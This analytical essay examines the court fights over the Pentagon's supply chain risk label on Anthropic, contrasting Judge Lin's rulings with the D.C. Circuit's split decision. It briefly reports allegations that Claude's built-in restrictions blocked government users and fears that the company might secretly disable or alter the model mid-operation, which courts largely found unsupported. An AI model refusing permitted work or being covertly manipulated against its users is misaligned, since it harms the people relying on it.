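On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that requires only a finding that the company will probably win. It blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the supply chain label. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

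Lin's ruling of 27 August was a summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial. A judge may grant one only if no reasonable person could find for the losing side on the facts that matter. Anthropic won its free speech and due process claims and most of its administrative law claims, but not its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin permanently blocked the measures but, as MeriTalk notes, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

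The most damaging document was a four-page memo by Michael, which was the government's entire written rationale. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited the company's terms of service, its alleged demand for a say in operations, and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. He also complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated that complaint as direct evidence that speech was a motive. It is strong evidence, because an official making a case about sabotage did not need to mention the press. But Michael also gave other reasons, so the memo fits mixed motives better than a single one.

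The measures were also poorly suited to the stated fear. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version first. The government did not dispute this. In a 17 March declaration, Michael still warned of a shut-off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk that Anthropic would tamper with an update. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind and relied instead on having lost "trust" in the company.

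Even a well-founded fear of tampering would not have explained why the measures were so broad. Trump's ban covered the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies. Hegseth's boycott would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department. The government admitted that no statute authorised the boycott, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

Officials also did not act as if they were dealing with a saboteur. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording: "I think we are very close here." By April other parts of the government were arranging to use Mythos.

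Lin also found signs of pretext. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters described none. Suspicious timing and skipped steps are on the *Arlington Heights* list, though Lin relied on the 2019 census case.

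The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly, and that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating afterwards. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without worrying anyone, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In her view, the government was bargaining in private while making an example of the company in public. She thought it might well have quietly signed a deal after making that example.

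Her explanation is plausible, but the label could also have been a way to pressure Anthropic in negotiations. Hegseth threatened it on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. A negotiator who carries out a threat and then keeps talking may just want the term accepted. In that case, the sabotage claim would still be a pretext, but Hegseth would have been punishing Anthropic more for refusing to sell on his conditions than for a newspaper interview.

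### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second case arose because Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in both courts, and did so on 9 March.

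The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her two colleagues disagreed, and on 25 September the court upheld the label by 2 votes to 1.

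Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. His argument, published by Reason, rests mainly on a timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it the $200 million agreement. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas also gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, such as "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling". He noted that most of Hegseth's post was about the contract, and that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official act is lawful.

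The timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon was not punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that officials punished the company for defying them in public during a negotiation, because Anthropic had not done that before. The timeline also weakens the government's own explanation, since Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its relationship with the Pentagon and had previously brought no reprisal. The demand for new terms and the public quarrel were both recent by late February, so the dates alone don't show which one led to the exclusion.

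*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted, and that a dispute had arisen over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had seen more innocent explanations for similar incidents. The Centers for Disease Control had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

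Under the 2018 Act, a supply chain risk includes the danger that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority read neither word as implying bad intent, so a supplier that openly forbids some uses can be a risk even if it is honest. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

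Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded that Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, so it did not cover a supplier with unwelcome terms. She objected that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would immediately become a threat. Because she considered the label unlawful anyway, she did not decide whether it was retaliation. Only three judges have therefore ruled on the motive, Lin against the government and Katsas and Rao in its favour.

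### Why the courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law of 2010, aimed at an "adversary" | The 2018 Act, read as requiring no hostile intent |
| Acts under review | The government-wide ban, the boycott and the label | The label |
| Evidence | The Pentagon's file, plus emails and sworn statements from both sides | Normally the agency's file |
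| Deference on security | Owed, but not enough to rescue the Pentagon's reasons | "More deference" than usual |
| Anthropic's statement of 26 February | Criticism of the government | Refusal of a contract term |
| Finding on motive | Speech was a substantial motive | Speech was not the cause |

The courts disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. The ban on civilian agencies using Claude and the boycott of Anthropic by defence contractors are the hardest to explain by security, and the Washington court reviewed neither. It considered only the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of contractors' work for the military, which looks much more like an ordinary dispute with a supplier.

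Courts give the government more freedom to react to what its contractors say than to what everyone else says. Lin held that this rule did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would have won even under that rule.

The two courts applied different statutes, but that explains less about motive than about the rest of the case. Under the 2010 law, Lin considered whether Anthropic might covertly sabotage a system and found no "articulable basis" for that concern. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's published terms and did not need to believe in sabotage. Its ruling therefore does little to support the fear in Michael's memo that Anthropic would secretly interfere with Claude.

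Deference to the Pentagon probably mattered most. The courts agreed that judges know less than the Pentagon about national security. But Lin said that deference could not make up for evidence the government lacked. Katsas and Rao thought that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of a new technology, so they required only a contractual reason that made sense.

They also treated hostile language differently. Lin accepted that a few rude remarks do not prove retaliation, but distinguished a recent case in which such remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied an order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put the insults in the orders themselves. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post that banned it, and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance". Katsas focused on the underlying demand instead of this language.

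The judges did not divide strictly by the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, which invites suspicion of party loyalty. But Henderson, the government's harshest critic in the Washington case, was appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush.

Both rulings concern a decision that Hegseth made on a single day, based largely on the same memo, so they cannot both be right about his motive. Lin is more convincing on pretext, because the majority never had to explain how the email of 4 March fits a concern about sabotage, or why the man negotiating the contract wrote a risk assessment. She is less convincing in holding that nobody could reasonably doubt that speech was the cause, since two experienced judges did doubt it, although they were reviewing a narrower set of acts.

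The deal OpenAI announced with the Pentagon on the day of the ban could help settle the matter. It reportedly included some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei told his employees was "safety theater". If OpenAI obtained limits much like those Anthropic wanted, the contract term cannot have been the Pentagon's real objection. If OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" with no meaningful limit, Katsas's explanation becomes more convincing.

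### Further appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

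The request was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. A reversal based on Henderson's reading of the statute would remove the label without settling why Hegseth imposed it.

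The government appealed Lin's March injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her August judgment. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the label under the 2018 Act keeps it out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them.

Congress may change the law before the courts agree. A defence bill pending in July would have barred the Pentagon from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

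### A supplier's terms and the public's access

The Pentagon case is poor evidence about why governments keep frontier models from the public, because the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and ordinary customers could use the model throughout. The Pentagon was also asking for fewer limits on a model, whereas restrictions on frontier AI add them.

Punishing one company is also different from suppressing the public, although it can discourage others from speaking. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would deter professionals from debating the technology's risks. If an engineer stays silent about a dangerous military use because her employer wants government contracts, public debate suffers, but she can still use any model on the market.

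The surveillance clause is more relevant to the fear that governments want power over their citizens. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract without that limit. However, the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and Lin did not find that it planned to surveil Americans. It could have objected to a supplier's veto without intending to carry out mass surveillance.

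Lin's findings make it somewhat easier to believe that the administration would use a security power against Anthropic for reasons other than security, which is relevant to judging the export controls of June 2026. But a different department imposed those controls and lifted them within three weeks, while the Pentagon has defended its label for nine months.
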